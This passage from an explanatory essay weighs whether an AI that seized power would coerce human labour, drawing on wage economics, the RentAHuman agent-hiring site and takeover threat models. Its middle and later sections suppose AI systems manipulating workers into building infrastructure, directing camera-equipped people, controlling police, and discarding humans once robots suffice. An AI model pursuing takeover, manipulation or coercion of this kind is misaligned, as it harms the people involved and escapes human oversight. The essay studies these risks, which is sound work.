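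Smith's argument also has an exception, which he illustrates with horses. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once there were motor vehicles, people could make more profitable use of the land and care that horses needed. People and AI both need energy. If AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into more computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks governments would probably prevent this. When he reposted the essay, Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, in 2026, he added that he had only said good jobs were possible, and that some limit on data centres' use of land and energy might be necessary.

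Matthew Barnett, then writing for the research group Epoch AI, replied to the general argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). Comparative advantage shows that people gain from trading with AI, he wrote, but not that they gain enough to eat. He used a standard economic model in which the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

wage = *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a*−1) × *K*^*b*

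Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of labour, including AI that can replace people, and *K* is capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents *a* and *b* are between 0 and 1. With *a* = 0.6, an AI workforce that made labour 100 times as plentiful would cut wages by 84 per cent if nothing else changed. If capital also grew a hundredfold and *b* were 0.3, wages would fall by 37 per cent, because the supply of land would still be fixed. *A* would have to rise by nearly 60 per cent to offset that fall.

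Barnett thinks technology might well keep up for many years but will eventually approach physical limits. In an economy without AI, wages can't stay below what a person needs to live, because workers would starve and the shortage of labour would push wages back up. With AI, wages can fall as low as the cost of running an AI. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance that they will within 100.

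Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *Life after work* (2025) that most people would become much better off because they could live on income other than wages, such as investments. Smith likewise assumes that people own the AI. But an AI that had taken over would not have to respect anyone's investments.

Without human ownership, Smith's more hopeful forecast, that human work will stay valuable, gives an AI in control more reason to enslave people than Barnett's does. If Smith is right, a captive could produce far more than he consumed, and Domar's landowners turned to force in that situation. If Barnett is right, a captive would eventually produce less than he consumed, so nobody would gain by owning him.

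### Agents that hire people

AI agents can already pay people for physical work. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February 2026 as a website where agents hire people for jobs such as making deliveries and taking photographs. Its homepage included the line "AI needs your body". According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job.

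The site attracted many more people than it had work for. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* cites WIRED's count of more than 518,000 sign-ups by the middle of that month. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that the site had earlier claimed over 70,000 people, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. It adds that 30 people applied for a $40 job collecting something from a post office, yet the job was still not done. A reporter worked through the site for two days and earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent* (2026).

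RentAHuman's profile at Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, lists later uses, including data collection for AI and robotics companies and a laundromat that an AI manages. This is the company's own account, and it had a staff of three. The site shows that an agent with money can look for human workers without forcing anyone, but it doesn't yet show that the agent can reliably get much done with them.

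### A period of dependence, and afterwards

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running. An AI that seized power now would have to keep those people working, most obviously by paying them. Miners and chip engineers already do this work for wages, and many would not need to know that their employer had changed. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* imagines AIs persuading people to build power stations and chip factories while letting them believe it was their own idea. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could talk people into acting against their own interests, but taking a well-paid job would not seem to be against their interests.

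Threatening workers would be risky for an AI, because tens of millions of people can strike and a technician can ruin a batch of chips without a guard noticing. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* predicts that a superintelligent AI would avoid trying to destroy humanity, because millions of people would fight back and smash its computers, and would be a "cruel optimizer" instead. The risk of resistance gives an AI a reason to manipulate people rather than attack them, but only while they can still do it serious damage.

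Lee describes an arrangement much closer to the enslavement scenario, in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do exactly what it tells them. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. It would take far more than a thousand workers, though, and he hopes people would refuse. The cameras would also make guarding cheaper, which in Domar's terms makes a captive more profitable. Refusing would be dangerous if an AI already controlled the police and the army, so literal enslavement is conceivable during this period.

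An AI in control would need fewer people as robots improved. Cotra points out that once it needed only thousands or hundreds, coerced people or willing helpers could be enough. It would then have no use for the labour of the other eight billion.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the later stages by what would happen if people stopped working. At "adequacy", machines could just about keep an industry going without people. At "parity", losing the people would do less damage than losing the AIs. From "supremacy" onwards, output would be higher without people, so human workers would not be worth the cost of their food. Chess has already reached this stage, since a human partner makes the computer play worse.

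Most people who fear a takeover have a system at or near this last stage in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to kill people because people are in its way. The economist Anton Korinek expects people to become irrelevant rather than face violence. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of one of his talks, describes how an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines" could run perfectly well.

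Forced labour is more likely after an early takeover by less capable AI than after one by a superintelligence. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs no more intelligent than people could still defeat humanity if they outnumbered us and worked together. If they did so before there were enough good robots, they would depend on human workers for years.

An AI might also keep people for reasons other than work. Domar noted that some owners may have kept slaves for prestige after slavery stopped being profitable. The robot Byrnes imagined keeps people drugged and captive only so that they will thank it, and they would have no work to do.
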